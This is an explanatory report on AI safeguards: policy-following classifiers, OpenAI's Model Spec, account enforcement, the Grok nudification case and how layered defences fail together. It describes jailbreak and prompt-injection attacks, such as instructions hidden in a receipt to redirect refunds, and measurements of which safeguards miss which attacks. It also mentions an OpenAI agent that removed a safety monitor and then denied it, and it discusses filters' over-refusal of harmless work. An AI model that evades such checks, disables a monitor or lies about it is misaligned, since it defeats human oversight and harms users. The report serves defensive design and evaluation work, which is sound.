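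| Model and method | Separate rules | With exceptions and conditions | With invented terms |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.5, whole policy at once | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| GPT-5.5, one rule at a time | 47.8% | 51.5% | 12.1% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy at once | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |

The fall from 38.6% to 2.0% is the most useful result for anyone writing a policy. Real policies are full of exceptions, and the specialised classifier could hardly use them when it had to connect them to the rules itself. It did far better when the researchers gave it one rule at a time with the relevant context. This suggests writing each exception next to the rule it changes. Checking every rule separately requires many more checks, though, because the policies at the second level had nearly 29 rules each.

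These percentages understate how well the models would do in a product that only has to decide whether to block a conversation. A model that found five of six broken rules got no credit in this test, but it would still have blocked the conversation. Some of the apparent failures may also be labelling errors, because language models wrote and labelled the test. Experts agreed with more than 90% of the labels they checked.

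These classifiers also might not follow the policy at all. In *LPG*, Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) took conversations that broke a rule and deleted only that rule from the policy, which made "safe" the correct verdict. The DynaGuard classifier switched to "safe" in only 36% of cases, while Qwen3-4B, a small general-purpose model, did so in 64%, or 82% when it reasoned first. Reordering the rules also lowered DynaGuard's accuracy from about 82% to 74%.

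DynaGuard had apparently learned what harmful content usually looks like, and its decisions depended too little on the rules it was given. If a company deleted a rule to stop false positives, the filter might keep blocking the same messages. Staff should therefore test every policy edit with messages it should block and messages it should allow.

The same problem occurs with images. A photograph of an unclothed patient may be fine on a medical education site and unacceptable in an app for children. *PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) judged 265 images under different policies, so that nearly every image was acceptable under some policies but not others. The researchers also trained a classifier on pairs that had the same image but different policies.

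| Classifier | Accuracy, policies like those in training | Accuracy, new policies | Time per decision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama Guard 4 | 52.0% | 50.7% | 0.28 seconds |
| GPT-5.4 | 66.6% | 68.9% | 1.04 seconds |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.1% | 78.3% | 5.96 seconds |
| PolicyShiftGuard, larger version | 86.3% | 69.9% | 0.16 seconds |
| People | 88.0% | 90.0% | |

Llama Guard 4 did little better than chance. PolicyShiftGuard, the trained classifier, was fast and nearly as accurate as people on familiar kinds of policy, but its accuracy fell 16 points on new ones, where the much slower Gemini did better. The headings describe only PolicyShiftGuard's training, since the other models hadn't trained on either set. A company whose rules change in unexpected ways might reasonably prefer the slower model, at least until it has examples for training a faster one.

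Much recent work aims to keep the benefit of reasoning with less delay. Li and colleagues trained a classifier to do most of its reasoning in internal numbers instead of written sentences, then name the rule that the message broke. It ran about 11 times as fast as a similar model that wrote out its reasoning. *RealGuard* (2026) reports a delay of 57 milliseconds, compared with 792 for an earlier classifier that reasons in text, and slightly better accuracy on requests.

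Staff who get only a rule number lose the written explanation, but that may matter less than it seems. OpenAI warns that gpt-oss-safeguard's written reasoning can include invented policy language, whereas an auditor can check a rule number directly.

*Jev-Guard* (2026) checks each action an agent proposes against a policy that staff can edit as a tree of rules. A full review takes about 240 milliseconds, so 200 actions would add about 48 seconds, which most people would accept for work that takes an hour. Its accuracy varied within one test of software flaws, where it judged 97% of single pieces of code correctly but only 50% of code pairs.

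### Rules for users and rules for the model

OpenAI publishes its usage policies separately from its behaviour specification, the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the Spec covers how the model should behave and the usage policies cover how people may use the products.

A conversation can violate the usage policy but comply with the Spec, or the reverse. A user who asks for a friendly email and sends it to a million strangers has broken the usage policy, but the model has done nothing wrong. If the model flatters a user or falsely reports that it has finished a job, it has departed from the Spec and the user is blameless. When a jailbreak produces instructions for a bomb, both the user and the model are at fault. The company can use this distinction to decide whether to act on the account, the model or both.

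The Spec contains hard rules, which users and developers can't override, and defaults, which they can. Most of the hard rules are prohibitions, such as the one against helping to cause a catastrophe. By default the model avoids abuse, but a user who asks it to make fun of them should generally get what they asked for. When instructions conflict, the model should follow a chain of command that ranks OpenAI's hard rules above the developer's instructions and the developer's above the user's.

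On October 29, 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that as models take actions with larger consequences, they will more often meet situations their instructions don't cover, and they need to understand people's intentions to handle them well. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the revision also retired most of the detailed style guidance and added a section on using context, such as earlier conversations, to work out what a person wants.

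The change may be smaller than the new headings suggest. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found them similar in philosophy and in practice. The chain of command is fundamentally the same, and the most serious prohibitions haven't changed. Mowshowitz still regards the Spec as a set of rules for action, in contrast to Claude's constitution, which emphasises character. (That document describes how Claude should think and behave, and is separate from the constitutions that Anthropic uses to train classifiers.)

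Users can now explicitly override the guidance on controlling side effects, which used to have the highest authority. Mowshowitz regrets this change, but reports a Claude model's assessment that it makes little practical difference. A new rule at the highest level requires the model to treat the side effects of its actions as real, even when the task appears to be a simulation, unless somebody explicitly says otherwise. The rule is precise, and it is useful because an agent that mistakes a real task for a test could do real damage.

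OpenAI makes a good case for precise rules. Two people can usually agree on whether an answer complies with a specific rule. Outsiders can then tell a fault from a deliberate choice, and staff can write tests for compliance. Written rules also make policy changes visible. If the only instruction were to be helpful and safe, people would have nothing definite to argue about, and the model's answers would in effect set the limits. A more intelligent model wouldn't remove this problem, because reasonable people disagree about values even when they agree on the facts.

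The case for judgement is that rules can't cover every situation an agent will meet, and a model that follows its instructions literally may do something their author would hate. Adding exceptions helps only as long as the reader can keep track of them. When Zhang and colleagues added exceptions to a full policy, even GPT-5.5 did much worse at classification. A model trained on its own specification might do better, but the result is a reason not to fix every problem found in testing by adding another clause.

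Judgement is harder to check, and a company can use it as an excuse. If a tester reports that a model acted without enough care, the company can reply that the model weighed the circumstances and reached a defensible answer. Mowshowitz's main criticism of the new Spec, which is related, is that many of its new examples have obvious answers, so neither the model nor the reader learns from them what to do in a hard case.

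Precise rules seem better for severe harms and for anything that could get users banned, since people should be able to know the grounds for a ban beforehand. Judgement is more useful for the many ordinary choices an agent makes during a task. Neither helps if training fails to produce the intended behaviour. OpenAI says its models don't yet fully reflect the Spec. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, points out that a week before the revision the company had disclosed that one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied it, which almost anyone would recognise as wrong without a clearer rule.

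### Warnings, bans and later review

Live filters check a conversation as it happens, while enforcement against an account usually depends on a pattern of requests. For example, one request for a short political post is unremarkable, but three hundred similar requests, each for a post in the voice of a different invented person, suggest an organised campaign.

To find such patterns, Anthropic uses what it calls hierarchical summarisation. A model first summarises each interaction, then examines an account's summaries together for signs of misuse that no single message reveals. Investigators also look for sudden jumps in activity and compare their findings with outside reports of abuse.

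A company can respond to violations in steps. *Generative AI regulation can learn from social media regulation* (2024) recommends borrowing from social networks, which use warnings and strikes as well as bans. AI providers could also limit how much a suspicious user can do or apply stricter filters to them. A warning gives an honest user the chance to stop or explain, but an attacker who receives one learns to be more careful. For the most dangerous subjects, a company may therefore prefer to investigate quietly first.

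A strike system can close innocent people's accounts because of classifier errors. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless requests, the errors are independent, and three flags in a year close an account. An innocent person who sends 200 requests that year has about a 0.1% chance of losing the account. For someone who sends 5,000, the chance is about 88%, so the rule would mostly punish heavy use. Real errors tend to cluster around certain subjects, which raises the risk for people such as security analysts and novelists. A fairer system would consider how much each person uses the product, let old strikes expire, and have a person read the flagged conversations before closing an account.

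Bans have some effect, and OpenAI would probably have banned the account of a real attacker who carried out UK AISI's jailbreak of its safeguards. But a banned user may open another account or switch to a downloaded model.

All of this reduces users' privacy somewhat, because a provider's systems have to process everyone's conversations to find one dishonest account. Anthropic has a separate tool that groups conversations by topic, so that staff can study how people use Claude without reading individual chats. But an investigation into one account soon requires somebody to read its chats and check what the user did.

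### What users say about moderation

Lan Gao and colleagues at the University of Chicago studied the rules of 14 popular generative AI tools and more than 1,000 Reddit posts about how the tools enforce them. Most companies explained what they prohibited, but often spread the explanation across terms of service, help pages and FAQs. Few said exactly how to report a problem or appeal a decision.

Users generally thought the tools were good at blocking obviously malicious content, such as explicit images and scams. They complained mostly about restrictions on harmless work. Writers of historical and fantasy fiction couldn't get help with violent scenes, and artists ran into blocks on ambiguous words. The same request might succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. Explanations were vague, and appeals could be very slow. One user had stopped using the tool for fear of setting off arbitrary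 warnings.

People rarely post on Reddit about a filter they never noticed, so the posts can't show how common these problems are. They are better evidence of how a false positive affects a person. A company counts one blocked request, but the user may also avoid the subject from then on, and no false positive rate includes the requests they never make.

The researchers recommend clearer policies, more useful explanations, and warnings in place of some blocks. They also suggest publishing lists of banned terms, which would help honest users but also show everyone else what to reword, as Roblox's masking did. For many products, it would be enough to name the rule a request broke and offer an appeal, without revealing which word triggered the filter.

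Appeals also help the company. Each successful one is a documented false positive that staff can add to the tests they run before the next update. Social networks offer little guidance on handling appeals. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026) found only two platforms, Reddit and X, that described appeals when discussing how they moderate AI-generated content, and neither explained how an appeal about such content would differ from any other.

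### Verified access

For high-risk dual use, a company can ask users to prove who they are. Anthropic does this through the cybersecurity and life-sciences programmes that give access to Mythos. OpenAI opened a similar programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026. Individuals can verify their identity through it, and companies can apply for their teams.

Verification shows that the person asking for an exploit works for a security company, which the provider can't tell from the request alone. But it doesn't confirm that the company's client has agreed to the test, and it can't distinguish an honest employee from a dishonest one or from someone who has stolen the account. Providers therefore still need to keep records and watch for misuse. For the riskiest work, they could also ask for evidence of permission to test the specific system.

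People outside large institutions often have the most trouble proving their credentials. A hospital security team has a known employer, but a student, an independent researcher or a volunteer who maintains free software may have nothing comparable. Some of these people find important flaws. Applicants may also have to give identity documents or details of unpublished research to a company that could one day compete with them.

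A provider could exclude fewer legitimate users by accepting other evidence, such as a record of responsibly reported flaws or a reference from a verified organisation. It could also grant access in stages, with modest permissions first and more after a period of normal use. These measures take staff time, and an attacker might imitate some of these signals. Even so, an imperfect programme can be better than blocking the whole category, which excludes every legitimate user, provided that the provider limits what a wrongly approved user could do.

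### Grok and the EU ban on nudification

In late December 2025 and early January 2026, users of the social network X asked Grok, a chatbot made by xAI, to edit photographs of real women so that they appeared in bikinis or underwear. Some of the pictures showed children. Users could ask in a public reply to a photograph, and Grok would post the result there.

xAI's acceptable use policy already prohibited pornographic depictions of real people. That rule was aimed at users, and the product let them break it with one short sentence. The wording was also too narrow. A picture of a woman in a bikini isn't necessarily pornographic, yet an edit that undresses her without her consent can humiliate her all the same. A classifier built faithfully from the written rule might have allowed many of these images.

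On January 9, X limited image generation through Grok's account to paying subscribers. This probably reduced the number of images and made users easier to identify, but anyone who paid could still use it for prohibited purposes. On January 14, X announced technical measures to stop the Grok account from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing, including for subscribers. Journalists soon found that the separate Grok app still allowed these edits. A retest of a finding like this should therefore cover every product that uses the same model.

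The European Union bans AI nudification apps regardless of what a company's own usage policy allows. The ban has applied since December 2, 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). It also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material. An amendment to the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, introduced the ban. The amendment entered into force in July, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

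The AI Act mainly places duties on organisations that supply AI systems or use them professionally. A provider therefore has to consider what its product will produce when customers attempt a prohibited use. Forbidding that use and closing the accounts of those who disobey isn't enough to comply with a ban of this kind.

Engineers still have to turn the law into labels, thresholds and tests, and they face the same difficulty as with the exploit. A photograph doesn't show whether the person in it has agreed to the edit. A swimwear shop might have that person's written permission to change the outfit, but a stranger who copied the picture from a social network without permission could upload the same file with the same request. Unless the provider can reliably check consent, it will probably have to refuse both.

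## How the layers compare and combine

In this comparison of the five kinds of fix, M marks entries based on a measurement or a documented case, and R marks entries based on reasoning about how the fix works.

| Fix | Time to deploy | Ease of reversal | Coverage of unseen attacks | Cost to harmless users | Running cost | Ease of audit | Survives release of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
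| Training | Weeks to months (M) | Hard, except by returning to the old weights (R) | Fair, best for attacks like those in training (M) | Some over-refusal (M) | None (R) | Hard (R) | Yes, until someone fine-tunes the model (M) |
| Blocklist | Minutes (M) | Easy (R) | Poor (M) | High for ambiguous words (M) | Almost none (R) | Easy (R) | No (R) |
| Fixed rule on actions | Hours to days (R) | Easy (R) | Very good within its scope, none outside it (M) | Low to moderate (M) | Almost none, unless people approve actions (R) | Easy (R) | No (R) |
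| Classifier | Weeks (M) | Fairly easy with the old version to hand (R) | Good, but varies with the attack (M) | From very low to the loss of a whole subject (M) | Low with probes, higher with separate models (M) | Hard (R) | No (R) |
| Policy and account enforcement | Minutes to publish, longer to enforce (R) | Easy for a rule, slow for a ban (R) | Fair, but only after the event (R) | Mistaken bans, less privacy (R) | Staff time (R) | Easy for rules, hard for single decisions (R) | Only as licence terms (R) |

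Researchers have mostly measured how many attacks a fix stops and how many harmless requests it blocks. The entries on reversal and auditing are all based on reasoning rather than measurement. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) makes the usual assumption that fixed rules are cheap to run and audit and that language models acting as judges are not, but acknowledges not having measured this. Some of the M entries also have little evidence behind them. The "weeks" entry for classifiers is based mainly on one company, Anthropic, which patched Fable 5's cybersecurity filter in under three weeks and took several weeks to rewrite its biology filter.

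In general, the fixes that a company can release fastest stop the fewest unfamiliar attacks. Fixed rules on actions are an exception, but they only work when the model has to use a tool to cause the harm. They can't stop a chatbot from explaining how to make a poison, because it can do that without a tool. Most products therefore need several layers, and their safety depends on how much each layer stops that the others miss.

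### Whether misses multiply

Engineers use the term "defence in depth" for combining several imperfect protections. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) compares this to nuclear safety, which relies on surveillance and emergency plans as well as reliable power stations. The paper also examines whether different AI safety techniques fail in the same ways.

Suppose a product has three layers of protection, each of which misses 10% of harmful requests when tested alone, and it receives 10,000 such requests. If the layers' errors are independent, 1,000 requests get past the first layer, 100 get past the second and 10 (0.1%) get past all three. If the second and third layers each miss half of what reaches them, 250 (2.5%) get through. If all three layers miss the same requests, 1,000 (10%) get through, and the second and third layers block nothing that the first didn't. Testing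 each layer separately can't distinguish these cases, although the third case lets through 100 times as many harmful requests as the first.

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the formula for two layers that check the same request:

$$P = p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares of attacks that each layer misses, and *P* is the share that both miss. The correlation *ρ* is 0 when the errors are unrelated and 1 when the layers miss exactly the same attacks. If each layer misses 10% of attacks and the correlation is 0.44, about 5% get past both. The second layer is still worth having because it halves the misses. However, a company that multiplied the two rates would expect only 1% to get through.

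### Seven safeguards around one model

Alotaibi and Ahmed tried to measure this correlation in an August 2026 study. They put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small open-weight model with weak safety training, and tried to get answers to 100 harmful requests. Their main attack was a program that surrounded each request with stock sentences and kept recombining them, favouring the versions that came closest to working. They ran it against each safeguard separately, using knowledge of how that safeguard worked, and repeated everything three times. In a second attack, a language model read the target's replies and reworded the request. This attack used about 24 prompts per request, compared with 720 for the main attack.

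| Safeguard | Main attack succeeded | Rewording attack succeeded | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 74% | 22% | 8% |
| Filter for improbable text | 72% | 24% | 8% |
| Filter for unusual tokens | 74% | 24% | 8% |
| Probe on early activations | 75% | 21% | 15% |
| Probe on middle activations | 73% | 21% | 26% |
| Safety instruction in the system prompt | 75% | 7% | 39% |
| Vote over answers to garbled copies of the prompt | 65% | 19% | 20% |
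| Safety classifier | 3% | 19% | 26% |
| All except the classifier | 57% | | 82% |
| All seven | 2% | | 83% |

Among the 15 pairs of safeguards that leave out the classifier, attacks tended to succeed on the same requests, with correlations from 0.49 to 0.65. This is weak evidence that the safeguards share weaknesses, because repeated runs of the attack on the model with no safeguards had an average correlation of 0.62. The highest pair exceeded that average by only 0.026, much less than the variation between runs.

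Much of the correlation arose because some harmful answers are easier to extract than others. Adjusting for this difference removed 71% of the correlation. The study therefore can't show that any two of these safeguards share a weakness because of how they work, nor does it show that they are independent.

The correlation can also be misleading when safeguards block nothing. The researchers tested every safeguard on the same 800 attack prompts, and the filter for improbable text and the early probe had a correlation of 1 because neither blocked any of them.

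Using all seven safeguards instead of the classifier alone barely changed the success of the main attack, but raised refusals of harmless requests from 26% to 83%. Without the classifier, the other six together let through 57% of attack requests, slightly fewer than the 65% that the best of them let through alone. The researchers had expected 47%, the share of requests on which all six had failed when tested separately.

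The full stack also refused more harmless requests than the separate tests suggested. Tested separately, the safeguards refused 60 of the 100 between them, but the stack refused those 60 and another 23. Some safeguards change the prompt or the model's instructions, and these changes can together cause refusals that none would cause alone.

The best safeguard also depended on the attack. The classifier nearly stopped the main attack but let through 19% of the rewording attacks, even though the rewording program tried a thirtieth as many prompts. The safety instruction did nothing against the main attack but cut the success of the rewording attack by two-thirds. The filter for improbable text blocked every prompt that carried an older kind of attack, a string of gibberish added to the request, though it looks useless in the table. A company that tested with only one kind of attack could easily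 keep the wrong layers.

These results come from small, old models and single-message attacks, so a commercial product may behave differently. On the second model, Llama 2, the main attack succeeded on only about 15% of requests, too few for stable correlations. The full stack also refused every harmless request on that model. The harmless requests closely resembled the harmful ones, so ordinary users would probably be refused far less often than 83% of the time. The tests used an automated grader to identify successful attacks, and a human check of mostly difficult cases found that it had missed some.

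### Fixed rules and language models as judges

Safeguards may complement each other better when they work in very different ways. Yang's October 2026 study compared 174 fixed text patterns with several language model judges on 1,119 agent actions, 560 of which were dangerous enough to block.

The patterns missed 13.4% of the dangerous actions, and one judge missed 10.5%. Together they missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their errors were independent. Two judges with individual miss rates of 10.5% together missed 5.2%, almost five times the 1.1% expected. Choosing judges from different companies didn't clearly help. These results fit earlier evidence from Cunningham and colleagues that a probe and a classifier make more independent errors than two classifiers do.

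A layer's accuracy was a poor guide to what it added to the other layers. Extra rules for cloud services cut the pattern layer's misses by a fifth, but caught nothing that any three judges had all missed. A crude list of 50 patterns missed 85.7% of dangerous actions, yet by Yang's stricter count it caught two or three actions that three judges had let through. A company deciding whether to keep a filter should check what it catches that the other layers miss.

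A judge's miss rate depends on whether actions it sends to a person for review count as stopped. One judge missed 1.4% of dangerous actions if review counts as stopping them, and 9.8% if it doesn't. The lower figure applies only to a company that has people available to do the reviews.

No attacker in this study adapted to the safeguards, so the results probably overstate how well the fixed patterns work. The standard rules missed 52.9% of actions involving cloud services, which they weren't designed to cover. A test that Yang specified in advance also did not establish that the errors of rules and judges were independent. On another team's collection of risky code, every layer missed most cases, and the errors of rules and judges overlapped considerably more.

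### Filtering both the request and the answer

Many products use a classifier to check both the requests to a model and its answers. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta tested its largest Llama 3 model with the Llama Guard 3 classifier checking the requests, the answers or both. The figures are relative to the same model without the classifier. The column for independent errors is the product of the results for the two filters used separately.

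| Language | Violations left, request filter | Violations left, answer filter | Violations left, both | Both, if errors were independent | Extra false refusals, answer filter | Extra false refusals, both |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| English | 24% | 25% | 14% | 6% | +25% | +102% |
| German | 43% | 40% | 23% | 17% | +14% | +37% |
| Hindi | 46% | 46% | 29% | 21% | +14% | +62% |
| Thai | 57% | 61% | 49% | 35% | +8% | +39% |

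In every language, the two filters together left more violations than independent filters would have, as expected when both are the same model. In English, adding the request filter to the answer filter removed nearly half of the remaining violations, but raised false refusals from a quarter above the original number to about double it. That increase would be much easier to accept if the original rate was 0.5% than if it was 10%, but these figures don't include the original rate.

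Which filter worked better also depended on the type of harm. For hate speech, the answer filter removed 82% of violations and the request filter removed 36%. For suicide and self-harm, the request filter removed 62%, and adding the answer filter made no difference. A developer could therefore use different filters for different harms instead of running both on everything.

In Meta's *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024), filtering both requests and answers with Llama Guard roughly halved violations on cybercrime-related requests. This setup wrongly refused 10% of borderline but legitimate requests, compared with 2% when Llama Guard filtered only the answers.

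Newer classifiers still face this trade-off. *TRACE* (2026) compared 18 of them and found that several, including Google's ShieldGemma models, blocked far too much. PolyGuard-8B, one of the better balanced, missed 9.58% of unsafe prompts and wrongly flagged 9.11% of safe ones. A company might use three classifiers with these rates and let any one of them block a request. If their errors were independent, together they would miss only 0.09% of unsafe prompts but flag about 25% of safe ones. If all three made the same errors, the rates would be the same as for one classifier.

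The harm from a mistaken flag also depends on what the system does next. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *SafeSpec* that systems usually stop the answer and show a fixed refusal, so a harmless user loses the whole answer when the flag is wrong. Their method instead returns to the last safe step of the answer, prompts the model to check for harm, tries several continuations and keeps the safest. On the open-weight model Qwen3-32B, it reduced attack success rates by 15%.

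DeepLearning.AI's *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that, in independent tests, the launch safeguards lowered Fable 5's score on a set of graduate-level science questions from 93.18% to 55.56%. On a broader test of agents, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled itself and Opus 4.8 passed 17.6% of those the safeguards diverted to it, for an overall rate of 22.0%. The safeguards therefore made little difference to the average user of an agent but a large one to scientists. Anthropic has since reduced the false positives, but Fable 5.1's cybersecurity filters still intervene more often than those of the less capable Opus 5.

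### Two zeros that mean different things

Two safeguards can stop every attack in a test and still offer quite different protection. *The Same Zero* (Yin, 2026) tested an agent that could transfer money, send email and delete files. Attackers planted instructions in material the agent read, and without defences they succeeded 33.3% of the time.

Yin compared two pairs of defences. The first pair was two fixed rules on actions, which required a confirmation recorded by the platform for risky actions and limited each tool to approved recipients and formats. The second pair was a safety instruction in the system prompt and a keyword filter. Both pairs reduced the attack success rate to zero, but the agent completed all 20 harmless tasks with the fixed rules and none with the instruction and filter.

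With the fixed rules, the model still tried to follow the planted instructions about half the time, but the software refused every attempt. With the safety instruction, the model tried 23% of the time. None of these attempts succeeded, and most left out a necessary detail such as the recipient. This result depends on the model's behavior, so a new model or a better attack could change it.

Both attack success rates rose above zero when Yin used the banking tasks in AgentDojo, a public benchmark. Attacks succeeded 0.5% of the time with the fixed rules and 1.9% with the other approach, compared with 4.3% without defences. The difference between 0.5% and 1.9% could be due to chance. All three attacks that got past the rules changed the user's password. The rules checked the recipient of an action, and a password change has no recipient. A programmer can close a gap like that completely once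 someone notices it.

The same distinction applies to trained classifiers, though Yin didn't test one. If a classifier stops 360 attacks out of 360, its true miss rate on similar attacks could be as high as about 0.8%. On different attacks it could be much higher, as the rewording attack showed for Alotaibi and Ahmed's classifier. A rule that limits payments to approved accounts doesn't depend on wording, so testing it with more attack prompts adds little evidence that it works. Testers learn more by checking that every payment goes through the rule and that the list of accounts is right.

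Sometimes no list can separate legitimate payments from malicious ones. In one harmless banking task, the user pays a new landlord whose account number belongs to the attacker in other tasks, so the rule has to allow both payments or block both. This is partly why the agent completed 79.7% of its banking tasks with the rules, compared with 86.6% without defences. The rules did not clearly help in AgentDojo's travel, office and messaging tasks, where legitimate recipients change too often for a fixed list. The original test was also small, and Yin designed both the test and the defences.

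### One invented finding at every layer

Suppose a furniture shop has a customer service agent that reads uploaded receipts and issues refunds. The shop rents the model from a provider. A tester hides an instruction in a receipt, and in 14 of 40 attempts the agent sends the refund to a card the tester chose.

| Layer | Within hours | Within weeks | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules on actions | Have staff approve every refund | Allow refunds only to the card that paid, and only for goods the warehouse has received | Keep the rules and end approval for small refunds |
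| Blocklist | Block the tester's exact sentence | Add nothing unless the same wording spreads | Delete it |
| System prompt | Tell the agent that receipts are information, not instructions | Test whether this makes it refuse genuine receipts | Keep it if it helps |
| Classifier | Run any available injection filter without letting it block | Tune it on varied attacks and the shop's own genuine receipts | Keep it and retest it with each new model |
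| Policy and accounts | Search the logs for the same trick and suspend accounts that used it | Write a clear rule about altered documents, with an appeal | Lift restrictions on cleared customers |
| Training | Report the finding to the provider | The provider adds similar attacks to its training data | Retest when the new model arrives, perhaps months later |

Human approval is the safest immediate response, but it takes too much staff time to keep up. If the shop handles 600 refunds a day and each check takes two minutes, staff will spend 20 hours a day on checks. The rule about the original card can probably be ready within days, and it stops this theft whatever the receipt contains. It doesn't stop a customer from using a hidden instruction to get a refund to their own card for a sofa they have kept, but the check with the warehouse does.

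The blocklist should contain the tester's whole sentence, because a shorter phrase such as "refund to card" appears on many genuine receipts. Even then, the list stops only someone who copies the sentence exactly, so it is worth having for a few days at most.

The shop should retest each layer differently. If the classifier and the new model stop all 40 repeated attempts, the attack could still work about 7% of the time, so the shop needs to make more attempts and try new wording. It can test the card rule without the model by sending the refund software a request with the wrong card number.

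Before deleting the blocklist, the shop can set it to record matches without blocking anything. Suppose staff have added shorter phrases over the weeks, and the list matches 31 receipts in a fortnight. Thirty are genuine, and the classifier also caught the other one. The list now adds only false positives, so the shop can delete it. The fixed rules should stay even if the provider's new model resists every attack in the retest, because they take little effort to maintain and don't depend on the model.

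### How stacked fixes cause harm

False positives can add up without anyone noticing. If five filters each wrongly block 0.5% of messages, with no overlap, the product wrongly blocks 2.5%. Each team can still report a rate of 0.5%, so the company also needs a limit on the false positive rate for the whole product, measured with every layer switched on. Alotaibi and Ahmed's result shows why adding up the separate rates isn't enough.

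Combining layers also makes responsibility harder to assign. When a shop's customer complains about a refusal, the model, the provider's classifier or the shop's own rules may have caused it, and the customer sees much the same message in each case. Each team may also tolerate a weakness because it expects another layer to catch it. The product's logs should therefore record which layer made each decision and which version was running.

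Model versions can change without warning. Yang asked for one model as a judge and received a different one in 50 of 112 batches. In 36 of those, the only sign was a field naming the model that had answered. A layer can also stop working, or never work at all. In Yin's AgentDojo tests, a rule meant to check email recipients looked for a field called "recipient", but the email tool called it "recipients", so the check never ran and produced no error message. A daily test using a harmless request that the rule should block would have exposed the mistake.

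Old patches tend to accumulate because the incentives favour keeping them. An employee who deletes a filter may get the blame for the next attack, while keeping it inconveniences many users who mostly don't complain. OpenAI's block on Brian Hood's name may have stayed in place for more than a year and a half. Companies do sometimes loosen or remove old filters, as Anthropic did when it narrowed Fable 5's biology filter, but Anthropic had planned to do so from the start and knew that the filter would frustrate legitimate users.

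Small patches rarely get that attention, so each one should have a named owner, a link to the finding that prompted it and a review date. On that date, the owner can switch the patch off in a test copy of the product and rerun the original attack and new variations of it. If the other layers stop them all, the owner can set the patch to only record matches, then delete it if it catches nothing that the others miss. If the original finding is lost, the owner has no attack to rerun and has to judge the patch by what it blocks in live traffic.
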